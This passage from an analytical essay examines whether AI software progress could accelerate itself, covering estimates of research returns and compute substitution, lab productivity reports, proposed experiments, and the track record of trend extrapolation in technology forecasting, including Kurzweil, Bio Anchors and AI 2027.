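The chess data are the best of these for software. Progress is the reduction in computing Stockfish needs to play at a given strength, and effort is the number of tests per day on the platform where developers try out changes to it. Efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and testing by 23 percent, so dividing the first rate by the second gives 2.4. But a statistical model that follows both series over time gives 0.83, so the two methods put chess software on opposite sides of the threshold. Erdil and colleagues trust the lower figure more, since neither series grew steadily enough for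 simple division to work.

The last four estimates use much less information, each combining a single average rate of progress with a count of authors who published in the field. SAT solvers are the only case whose whole range lies above 1, but nobody measured their doubling time directly. Erdil and colleagues inferred it from another paper's finding that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware, and from the assumption that hardware doubles every two years.

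Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied this approach to AI software in a 2025 report for the research group Forethought. They estimated that software progress would not accelerate by itself with a fixed number of human researchers, but might once AI systems did the research. Davidson and Thomas Houlden then simulated how far such an acceleration could go. Davidson has since said that r may well be below 1 already. Even if r starts above 1, he thinks it has a good chance of falling below 1 before software becomes ten billion times more efficient, a gain that would take about ten years at recent rates.

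Some readers objected that the simulation was far too elaborate for the evidence behind it. Davidson replied that an explicit model lets others change the assumptions and see how the results change. That is a good reason to publish a model, but running it thousands of times adds no information about r. Davidson acknowledges that the estimate of how much software can improve before reaching its limits also relies heavily on guesswork.

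### Can researchers replace computing power?

All these estimates treat research effort as one quantity. But AI research needs both thinking and computing power for experiments, and automation would increase the supply of thinking much faster than the supply of chips. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is still that λ exceeds β. If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of computing power caps research effort, and software progress could explode only if ideas became easier to find as technology advanced, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

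The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in that time. If computing and researchers are good substitutes, companies should have responded by buying much more computing per researcher. The slope from a regression of computing per employee on the relative price gives σ, and the estimate was 2.58, well above 1.

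But the largest models also grew, so an experiment close to the size of the best model needed more computing power every year. Whitfill and Wu's second version counts how many such experiments a company can run, instead of its raw computing power, and gives a σ of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

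The growth of research effort depends heavily on σ. Suppose that thinking and computing have equal weight, and thinking grows a thousandfold while computing stays fixed. Research effort then grows about 330-fold if σ is 2.58, but not at all if σ is zero.

The data can't show which version is right, and both have serious problems. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always one third of the computing used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Josh You of Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research and development computing that year for final training runs and the rest for experiments. Getting the ratio wrong would bias the estimates only if the true ratio changed over time. The assumption also makes the number of large experiments the same in every year, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge,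 so one of the two inputs that the second version compares has no real variation.

Even the first result depends on how computing prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but in their model it would rule out an explosion unless ideas became easier to find.

### Why the coefficients are hard to identify

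The economist Tjalling Koopmans explained the underlying difficulty in 1949 using supply and demand. Suppose that at a price p, people want to buy 12 − p tonnes of wheat and farmers want to sell p + w tonnes, where w is higher in years with better weather. The market settles where the two amounts are equal. If w is 0, 2 and 4 in three successive years, the price is 6, 5 and 4, and the quantity is 6, 7 and 8. A line through these points is the demand curve, because the weather changed supply but not demand.

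Suppose incomes happen to rise in the same years, so that people want 12 + w − p tonnes. The price stays at 6 while the quantity rises from 6 to 8 to 10. Someone with only these records could not tell how buyers respond to price. More years like these wouldn't help, however accurate the figures, because supply and demand always shift together. To identify the demand curve, we need something that changes supply without changing demand.

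AI research has the same problem. Companies hire more researchers and buy more chips when progress looks promising, so progress and effort would rise together even if extra effort made little difference. To measure the effect of effort, we need what economists call an instrument, which is something that changes effort for reasons unrelated to how promising the research is. Erdil and colleagues looked for one for chess software and found none they could defend. Whitfill and Wu used local wages as an instrument for the relative cost of researchers and got much the same pair of answers as before. But an AI boom could itself raise wages around San Francisco, so wages may not be independent of what the companies are doing.

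Research inputs and results have also grown together, with a correlation of 0.974 in the American productivity data. Erdil and colleagues calculate that this reduces 67 years of data to about three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. They could not rule out that λ is zero, which would mean that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity growth.

If effort and efficiency both grow perfectly exponentially, we can estimate only the ratio λ/β. For example, λ = 0.5 with β = 0.25 fits the same record as well as λ = 1 with β = 0.5. In both cases r is above 1, at 1.25 in the first and 1.5 in the second. But if AI systems took over the research when A was doubling every year, A would reach infinity after 5.8 years in the first case and 2.9 years in the second. So we can at best learn from a smooth exponential record which side of the threshold we are on, and only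 if we have measured both effort and efficiency correctly.

Research effort is hard to measure. A count of researchers doesn't account for differences in their quality, such as those between college graduates in 1949 and in 2015. It is also unclear whom to count. Progress in chess programs might depend on the few people who write the best ones, or on everyone who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow group usually grows much faster than the broad one, so counting only the narrow group gives a lower estimate of λ/β.

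Estimates of the exponents also depend on the form of the equation. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates, including some by Michael Porter and Scott Stern for industrial countries. Their estimates of one exponent range from 0.84 to 1.19 in one model and from 0.02 to 0.90 in another.

### Is the feedback already strong enough?

Instead of estimating r from history, researchers can ask how much each new AI system speeds up research on the next. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call growth in AI capabilities a self-sustaining acceleration if it speeds up even when outside inputs, such as human researchers and training computing, stay fixed. They multiply three quantities, and the acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1:

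- the return to research, which is λ/β;
- the increase in research effort for each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index;
- the number of points gained when algorithms become more efficient.

The calculation uses 1 for the return to research, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. It takes the third quantity from the past relation between computing and the index, in which each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With a return of 1, AI progress feeds on itself only if a gain of 4.5 points doubles research effort, which works out to about 15 percent per point with continuous compounding. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

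The actual productivity gain per point seems to be below the threshold. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which dates from February 2025. At that time, trials had not shown that AI made programmers faster. In a 2026 survey for the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic's staff said AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded.

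This conclusion is fragile. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates of algorithmic progress, from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. Tenfold progress with tripling effort would make λ/β about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 percent, so 9 percent would be enough. The 9 percent is also an average, and the gains seem to be rising. If the whole fourfold improvement had come from the last eight points, each point would have added about 17 percent.

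Other corrections point the opposite way. The fourfold figure comes from the staff's own estimates, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Salaries are also only part of the cost of research. If human work accounts for a third of research effort, as one estimate of training costs suggests, making that work four times as productive raises total effort by only about 3 percent per point. METR (2026), a note by two of the paper's co-authors, calls the calibration "very loose" and describes the effect of better AI on algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link. The estimate is useful mainly because it shows which measurements would change the answer.

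Algorithmic progress may depend on growing computing power. Some new methods save a lot of computation only in very large models, so if a laboratory stopped scaling up, its algorithms might improve more slowly. In that case, past progress was faster than AI researchers could achieve with a fixed supply of chips.

An acceleration could also be narrow. AI is especially good at problems where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as making a program run faster. But a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, in which AI rapidly improves some components until the others limit overall progress. Someone who measured r during a spurt might find it above 1 and wrongly conclude that it would stay there.

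Feedback can run through money as well as software. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips, data and researchers. This is the second loop that Kurzweil described in 2001. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop can sustain an acceleration even when the software loop is too weak to do so alone. The revenue loop is slower, because companies have to build data centres and power plants, and it could weaken when spending on AI becomes large relative to the whole economy.

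### What laboratories report about themselves

Anthropic has published an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". That share rose from less than 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August, but the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September, reported no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. People still supervised the work that Claude led, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it.

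These findings are compatible. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, Amdahl's law implies that research would go only 1.35 times faster. Claude would have to do at least half the work this way for the pace to double. A growing share is therefore a sign that automation is spreading, but it can't show that the feedback is strong.

Other reports mostly measure activity. According to Anthropic, each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. He guesses that the sharp rise in late July came when staff gained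 access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Such spending shows that researchers find the agents useful, but it doesn't measure how much faster research goes.

A comparison of research decisions comes closer to measuring whether AI progress feeds on itself. Cunningham and colleagues report that in Anthropic's tests in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for models from 2025. But the value of a better decision depends on how often a poor one would have slowed the research.

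### Trials with and without AI

Randomised trials avoid many of these problems. Researchers decide by chance which tasks each person may use AI for, so differences in difficulty or enthusiasm average out. In the latest follow-up to its trial, reported in February 2026, METR found signs that AI tools made experienced programmers faster, but the margin of error included no effect. Many programmers had also held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. AI probably helped most with those tasks, so leaving them out would make the measured benefit too small.

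METR's original trial, from 2025, gave the opposite result. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on projects they knew well, with AI allowed on randomly selected tasks. They took 19 percent longer when they could use it, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current systems. The mistaken self-assessments are more relevant, because Anthropic's fourfold figure and the 1.4-fold to twofold gains in METR's May 2026 survey of technical workers both rely on people judging their own productivity.

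Even a perfect trial of this kind would not measure r. It compares having AI with not having it, while the feedback depends on how much more a better AI helps researchers than the one they already use. It also measures finished programming tasks, and faster programming speeds up AI research only if programming limits that research.

### Measurements that would settle it

AI companies could measure the coefficients directly, because they can change one input while holding the others fixed. To estimate λ, a company could give randomly chosen groups of AI agents the same software to improve and vary the number of agents. To estimate β, it could give the same agents the same budget to improve successive versions of the software. Suppose doubling the number of agents speeds up progress by 50 percent, so λ is about 0.6, and a fixed group's percentage improvement falls by a quarter each time the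 software's efficiency doubles, so β is about 0.4. Then r is about 1.2. If the company also upgraded the agents between versions, its estimate of β would combine the effect of a harder problem with the effect of more capable agents.

Cunningham and colleagues propose another experiment that could estimate σ, in which teams would receive random amounts of labour and experimental computing. They suggest using AI labour as a cheaper substitute for people. Doubling labour would reveal a σ near zero, because research effort would hardly rise, but it would barely separate values from 0.5 upwards. A tenfold increase would separate them better. If computing stayed fixed and the two inputs had equal weight, research effort would rise 4.6-fold for a σ of 2.58, 3.2-fold for a σ of 1, and only 1.8-fold for a σ of 0.5. An even cheaper option would be for companies to ask managers how much more progress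 they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. The answers would be much weaker evidence, given how badly the developers in METR's trial judged their own speed.

A company could measure the value of a better AI by giving some research teams a new model and leaving the others with the previous one. It should compare the teams on verified gains in the efficiency or ability of the AI they build, not on lines of code. The experiment would have to last long enough for teams to learn to use the new model, and teams would have to avoid sharing their discoveries until it ended. *From Grind to Grasp* usefully adds that the gain has to recur across a sequence of systems, each of which helps to build the next.

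Experiments cover only part of the process, so companies would also need to keep records of the whole. These should include spending on people, experiments and AI agents, the computing used in training, and the computing needed to reach a fixed level of ability. Outsiders have little data on the computing used in training since 2024, and almost none on how much laboratories spend on running agents for research, apart from a few figures such as those in OpenAI's chart. The records should also show how long it takes to get from an idea to a tested improvement, and from one trained system to its successor, because strong feedback can't produce rapid acceleration if each cycle still takes months.

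The results would support the fifth premise if r stayed above 1 through several doublings of efficiency, with human staff and computing fixed, and cycles became shorter. They would count against it if r stayed below 1, or if a tenfold increase in AI labour added little without more computing. Faster progress in a year when a company doubled its spending would not count either way, because the extra money could explain it. A clear result would still apply only to the range tested. An r of 1.2 over ten doublings would make a thousandfold gain in efficiency more plausible, but Kurzweil's billionfold gain in intelligence would require the feedback to continue far beyond that range.

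## How well extrapolation has forecast technology

Until AI companies run such experiments, forecasts of a singularity will depend mostly on extrapolating trends. Pigliucci objected that extrapolation is a bad way to predict anything unless we understand the causes. If he is right, people who extrapolated without a causal model should have done little better than people who guessed. Researchers can check this by hindcasting, which means making a forecast from only the data available by some past year and comparing it with what happened afterwards.

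### Moore's law and Wright's law

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas this way on the costs of 62 technologies, from beer and aluminium to transistors. In its general form, Moore's law is the claim that cost falls by a constant percentage every year. Wright's law, which the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, is the claim that cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. If y is the cost, t the time and x the total number of units made, the two laws are

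y = B·e^(−at) (Moore) and y = B·x^(−w) (Wright),

where B, a and w are coefficients that differ from one technology to the next.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula by William Nordhaus that combined the two fitted past costs well, but it forecast so erratically that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison, because its extra coefficient had let it fit random variation in the data. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between the remaining formulas.

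The two laws perform alike because production has usually grown exponentially too. If x grows at the rate g, Wright's law becomes y = B·e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with a = wg. Suppose total production grows by 20 percent a year and cost falls by 10 percent, both with continuous compounding, so that w is 0.5. If growth in total production then drops to 10 percent, cost will fall by only 5 percent a year under Wright's law but still by 10 percent under Moore's. The data contain too few changes of this kind to show which law is right.

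Agreement between the two laws adds little support to a forecast. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that their errors usually had the same sign and a similar size. So simple extrapolation has worked for many technologies even though no one has settled what caused the improvement, but mostly while production grew at a steady rate.

### How fast the errors grow

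A forecast is more useful with an estimate of its likely error. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived such an estimate by treating the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm changes by a fixed average amount, the drift, plus a random shock with standard deviation K. The shocks persist, so an unusually large fall in cost one year lowers the cost in all later years. To forecast, they start from the latest cost and extend the average yearly change in its logarithm over the past m years.

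This forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks arrive every year, and over τ years they add K²τ to the variance of the error. The average past change is also only an estimate of the true drift. Its variance is K²/m, and because the forecast multiplies it by τ, it contributes K²τ²/m. The total is

K²·(τ + τ²/m).

The next table calculates this for 20 years of data. The last two columns give the typical error as a factor, using Farmer and Lafond's estimates of K (0.15 for solar panels and 0.24 for transistors). The true cost should lie within that factor of the forecast about two times in three.

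| Years ahead | τ | τ²/20 | Sum | Solar panels | Transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.25 | 6.25 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 30 | 30 | 45 | 75 | 3.7 | 8.0 |

Most of the error in a five-year forecast comes from new shocks, but uncertainty about the true rate of improvement contributes more in a thirty-year forecast. Sixty years of data would cut the sum for the thirty-year forecast from 75 to 45, if the rate had stayed the same throughout.

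Actual errors were larger than this, because years of fast improvement tend to follow one another. With the year-to-year correlation that best matches the hindcasts, the typical error in a 30-year forecast rises to a factor of about 6 for solar panels and 17 for transistors.

Even so, these forecasts are much better than expecting no change when a technology improves quickly. Transistor prices fell at a continuous rate of about 50 percent a year, or almost 150-fold in a decade. Expecting no change would have been wrong by that factor, whereas extrapolation would typically have been wrong by a factor of three or four. Solar panels became only 2.7 times cheaper per decade, and extrapolation was typically wrong by a factor of about 2.2, a modest improvement on expecting no change.

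When a technology improves quickly, a forecast can be far off on the level but only slightly off on the date. An error of a factor of 17 in transistor prices amounts to less than six years of progress, while an error of a factor of 6 for solar panels amounts to about 18 years.

Farmer and Lafond tested their method with more than 6,000 hindcasts on 53 technologies, looking up to 20 years ahead. They based each forecast on only five yearly changes, which let them make many forecasts from short records. The errors grew as the forecasts looked further ahead, much as the model predicted. Beyond about 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though fewer forecasts reached that far.

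The choice of technologies probably makes the results look somewhat too good. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 but left out 13 that had not improved significantly over their whole records, including American nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to leave out. The hindcasts therefore show how well extrapolation works for technologies that turn out to improve, and understate the risk that a promising one won't.

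They also forecast the future price of solar panels, which was $0.82 per watt in 2013. They expected it to keep falling by about 10 percent a year and gave a 5 percent chance that it would be higher in 2030 than in 2013. By 2024 standard panels were selling for as little as $0.10 per watt, compared with a central forecast of about $0.27 in 2013 money. The price fell faster than they expected but stayed within their 95 percent range.

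### Extrapolation against expert judgement

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) found that formulas extrapolating past trends generally forecast the costs of six energy technologies better than experts did. They took ranges that experts had given in earlier years, produced ranges for the same technologies with Moore's and Wright's laws, and checked both against costs in 2019. The formulas' ranges contained the true cost much more often. Their central forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary by CMCC, an Italian climate research centre.

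But both methods underestimated progress in five of the six cases. Meng and colleagues attribute this to changes across the energy sector, where governments and markets drove costs down faster than before. These changes affected several technologies at once, so the six results are not independent. The forecasts also extended at most ten years ahead, and the researchers warn against concluding that formulas generally forecast better than experts.

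The experts' main weakness was giving ranges that were too narrow. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) notes that reviews of past forecasts often find serious overconfidence. Experts can also have a stake in the result. Farmer and Lafond report that for several decades, forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three.

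Experts are poor at turning their knowledge of a technology into a price, but they do better when researchers ask them about things they can observe. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2024), Sievert and colleagues ask experts how complex a technology's components are and how much each installation needs customising. They then use the record of similar technologies to estimate how fast costs should fall. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped with 83 to 100 percent of actual costs.

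### The case for causal models

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas gave the best-known argument against relying on past patterns, now called the Lucas critique. In the 1960s, American unemployment was lower in years when inflation was higher, which suggested that a government could keep unemployment low by accepting higher inflation. But the pattern depended partly on workers and companies not expecting the inflation. Once they expected it, they built it into wages and prices, and in the 1970s the country had high inflation and high unemployment together. Lucas concluded that nobody can use a past pattern to predict the effects of a policy that changes the behaviour behind the pattern.

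Extrapolating a technology trend can mislead when the inputs behind it are about to change. METR's time horizon grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, and so did the computing power used to train AI systems. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) link the two with a model in which investment in computing also produces better algorithms. In this model, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of computing. If the growth rate of computing halved, a horizon that had doubled every four months would double every eight, but extrapolating from the horizon alone would still predict a doubling every four months.

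Their model's forecast of a slowdown depends on the assumption that AI systems could not speed up software progress enough to cause a singularity without more computing power. The forecast is therefore no evidence against such a singularity.

Looking at causes can also reveal a limit before it appears in the trend. The cost of building coal power plants fell for most of the twentieth century, which lowered the price of their electricity. But Farmer and Lafond point out that coal, after inflation, cost about the same as in 1890 and accounts for roughly 40 percent of the electricity's total cost. If coal stays at that price and plants don't become more efficient, the total can fall by at most about 60 percent, even if every other cost drops to zero. Extrapolating the total cost from the years when it was falling would eventually have predicted electricity that cost less than the coal used to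 make it.

### Why simple methods often win

The evidence against extending trends at full strength comes largely from forecasting competitions that the statistician Spyros Makridakis has organised since 1982. Participants forecast large numbers of economic, industrial and other time series, and the organisers compare the forecasts with later data. In the first competition, with 1,001 series, and the third, with 3,003, complex statistical methods were on average no more accurate than simple ones. One simple method that did well extends the recent trend but reduces the growth a little in each period. It often beat methods that did not reduce the growth.

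Simple methods have not always won. In the 2018 competition, which had 100,000 series, the best method combined a simple smoothing formula with a neural network, and machine learning won in 2020, when entrants forecast sales at Walmart. A complex method can learn enough from so many related series, but forecasters of a technology often have only 20 or 30 yearly figures. The competitions also tested forecasts of annual series only six years ahead, so they are weak evidence about forecasts decades ahead.

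The economists Michael Clements and David Hendry explained in the 1990s why even a good causal model can forecast worse than a crude rule. Suppose a quantity has a normal level of 10, and a model correctly describes how it closes half of any gap each year. A new law raises the normal level to 14, and the quantity settles there. The model still uses a normal level of 10, so it forecasts 12 for the following year and makes the same error every year until somebody corrects it. A forecaster who expects no change is wrong only when the shift happens.

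Farmer and Lafond start their forecasts from the latest cost rather than from a line fitted to the whole record. At short range, this gave better forecasts than the lines Nagy and colleagues had used. But it helps less when the rate of improvement changes. If a forecaster averages the rate over the past 20 years, a new rate that began five years ago gets only a quarter of the weight.

Space launches are a recent example. *From Sputnik to Starship* finds that the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit has followed Wright's law closely, but that in about 2010, around the time SpaceX's Falcon 9 first flew, the cost began to fall faster with each doubling of the total mass launched. Someone forecasting from the record in 2009 would have had no sign of this change. The paper's central forecast is that the cost will fall from about $3,800 today to $300 in 2040.

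Which approach works better depends on what forecasters know about the changes ahead. When conditions stay much the same, a causal model adds little and has more coefficients to get wrong. When a change surprises everyone, a causal model usually doesn't help either, and a method that adapts quickly makes the smallest errors. A causal model is worth using if forecasters can see a change coming, have measured its effect, and can forecast the cause better than the outcome. Computing power partly meets these conditions because data centres take years to plan and build, but discoveries of better algorithms mostly don't.

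Forecasters can correctly identify what causes a technology's costs to fall and still choose the wrong structure for their model. *The structure of technological learning* applies several defensible versions of Wright's law to equipment that makes hydrogen from water. The versions differ, for example, in whether experience in one region lowers costs in another. Their projected costs differ substantially even when they all use the same learning rate.

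Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* combines the two approaches. It extends the trends in AI investment, computing, data and energy to 2030, then examines whether anything would stop each one. It concludes that growth will probably continue, and names the most credible reasons the trends might change, such as a loss of confidence among investors, a shortage of chips or power, or the automation of AI research. Readers can use these reasons to judge when to abandon the forecast, although the method doesn't produce a precise probability.

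### Kurzweil's dated predictions

In 2010 Kurzweil reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and counted 86 percent as correct. Stuart Armstrong, who worked on the S-curve research described earlier, asked volunteers to assess the same predictions independently. They rated the predictions right about as often as wrong, which Armstrong considered good for predictions ten years ahead.

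The predictions for 2019 did much worse. Armstrong split them into 105 statements and collected assessments from 34 volunteers, who rated more than half as plainly false. Kurzweil was better at forecasting what computers would be able to do than how people would use them. For example, he expected that by 2009 people would create most text by speaking to computers. Speech recognition improved greatly, but most people still prefer to type.

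These percentages don't measure how well extrapolation works. Many of the predictions are about habits, laws or fashions, and weren't extrapolated from any trend. Some overlap, so one mistake can count several times. The wide gap between Kurzweil's score and the volunteers' for the 2009 predictions also shows that scores depend heavily on who judges vaguely worded predictions.

One of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 directly tests his computing curve. He wrote in 1999 that $4,000, in that year's money, would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain. That was about $6,100 in 2019, enough to buy five of the best graphics cards for home computers. Together they performed roughly 7 × 10¹³ calculations per second at ordinary precision, or 5 × 10¹⁴ at the lower precision common in AI. The forecast was too high by a factor of between 40 and 300. If computing per dollar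 doubles every year and a half, the 20-year forecast was 8 to 12 years too early.

Kurzweil's forecast was wrong because he expected the doubling time for computing power per dollar to keep shrinking below a year, and it didn't. Computing still became far cheaper, so a constant growth rate would have been a better guide than his law of accelerating returns.

### One coefficient in Bio Anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a much more careful forecast, usually called Bio Anchors. She estimated how much computing it would take to train an AI as capable as a human, using several biological comparisons, including the computing power of the human brain and all the computation in the nervous systems of every animal in evolutionary history. She then estimated the growth of effective computing, which is the amount of computing used in training multiplied by how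 efficiently algorithms use it. She projected that effective computing would reach the required amount in the 2050s.

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that Cotra was right that more computing would drive AI progress, and roughly right about how much companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper. But she expected algorithms to become 30 percent more efficient each year, and later estimates put the gain at 200 percent, a tripling each year. Effective computing grew about 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she had forecast.

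Alexander puts the distance to cover at about twelve orders of magnitude. The next table shows how long that would take at constant growth rates.

| Growth rates used | Growth per year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Computing corrected | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| Algorithms corrected | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| Both corrected | 10.7-fold | 12 |

Correcting only the rate for algorithms removes nine of the 22 years. A tenfold error in the computing required would change the date by less than two years at the forecast rate. Critics had concentrated on the strange biological comparisons, which mattered much less. Cotra's own date was later than this simple calculation suggests, partly because she expected growth in spending to slow.

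Her figure for algorithms came mainly from a study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed to match a well-known system from 2012 had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68 percent a year. She lowered it to 30 percent because she thought progress on a narrow test might be faster than progress towards human-level AI. But even 68 percent was far too low. Matching an old system is easy, and researchers have already made most of the possible efficiency gains on it. Efficiency improves much faster on tasks at the limit of what AI can do.

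Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist warned early on that the forecast could depend on one or two such coefficients. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that the model used single values for these coefficients instead of ranges, which made its forecast overconfident. The forecast gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect.

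A reader, David Schneider-Joseph, found a different problem, which Alexander reported in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated how far AI algorithms fell short of the brain by comparing other technologies with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later, even though the gap should shrink as algorithms improve. At Cotra's own rate of 30 percent a year, algorithms would become about 190 times more efficient in 20 years, and at the rate Alexander cites, more than three billion times.

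Alexander judges the model mainly against today's expectations, not against an outcome. John Crox, who reviewed Tom Davidson's later version of the model, got a date of 2030 when he used the newer growth rates. Alexander finds that date plausible, but nobody can check it yet. The retrospective shows that Cotra's growth rate was wrong, but it can't show that reaching her computing threshold would produce human-level AI.

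### Forecasts that were too fast and too slow

*AI 2027* made the opposite error in its first year. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, worked on the scenario with Alexander and published it in April 2025. The scenario described month by month how AI might automate AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. When the group graded its 2025 predictions in early 2026, it found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. For instance, it had expected AI systems to solve 85 percent of a well-known set of programming problems by mid-2025, and the best solved about 75 percent. It judged most of its less precise predictions to be on schedule.

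If everything in the scenario continued at 65 percent of the predicted speed, the 33 months from its publication to the end of 2027 would become 51 months, ending in mid-2029. This assumes that later events will be delayed in the same proportion as early ones. But the later events depend on AI speeding up research, and the first year of results is little evidence of how strong that effect will be. The group also graded its own forecast, although it published specific numbers that others can check.

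Other forecasters have been too cautious. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other questions, expected it in 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert on its current panel was still substantially underestimating progress.

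These failures don't support a general rule that AI forecasts are too slow or too fast. The experts in the tournament forecast test results, while the scenario described a sequence of events, some of which depended on others. A fast rise in test scores also doesn't mean that the experts are equally wrong about AI's effects on the economy or on research, because that depends on how well the tests represent the work.

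### Three uses of a trend

Forecasters can extend a quantity a few years ahead, extend it by decades, or use it to predict a different kind of event. For example, they can use the same chart to forecast transistor prices next year, transistor prices in 2056 or the arrival of superintelligence. The evidence for each kind of forecast is very different, but people who appeal to the record of extrapolation often treat all three as one.

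The best evidence for extrapolation comes from short-term forecasts of the same quantity that the trend measures. Thousands of hindcasts show that extending a technology's recent rate of improvement gives useful forecasts for five or ten years, with errors of roughly the expected size. Forecasters have also been wrong to expect sudden breaks in the trends for solar power and falling birth rates. Such extrapolation is better than guesswork but far from certain. METR's original trend, for example, was too low by more than a factor of two within seven months.

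There is less evidence on forecasts more than ten years ahead, and Farmer and Lafond's main tests stop at 20 years. Their formula can be applied to longer forecasts, but the results can look misleadingly precise. On a straight extrapolation of Kurzweil's data, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second in the late 2070s. With 84 years of data and the K for transistors, the formula gives a typical error of only about six years in that date. The error is so small because the model assumes that the average rate of improvement never changes. Farmer and Lafond note that the growth of computing has sped up over long periods, and that Moore's law may therefore be a good approximation only for 50 years or less.

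Forecasting a different event also requires saying what level of the quantity is enough for that event and showing that nothing else is missing. Cotra tried to do both openly, which is why Alexander could find the mistake. The record of forecasting technological events in general is not encouraging. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* finds that *MIT Technology Review* did poorly at predicting which new technologies would become breakthroughs. It suggests watching components that have improved rapidly for decades, such as integrated circuits, because they often make new products affordable. That would help show what is becoming possible, but not which products people will buy or when.

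None of these studies tests whether a trend can predict a singularity. Testing this on past data would require some cases in which a singularity happened and others in which it didn't, and no technology has yet produced one. Von Foerster's forecast of infinite population failed, but one failed forecast about human population is weak evidence about forecasts for machines.

More hindcasts of the same kind would not fill this gap. Nagy and colleagues pooled 62 technologies by assuming that all of them improve by a similar process at different rates. The argument for a singularity is that AI will stop improving in the way other technologies do once it can do the research that improves it. Beer, solar panels and transistors never went through that change, so their records can't show whether, or how often, it leads to runaway growth.
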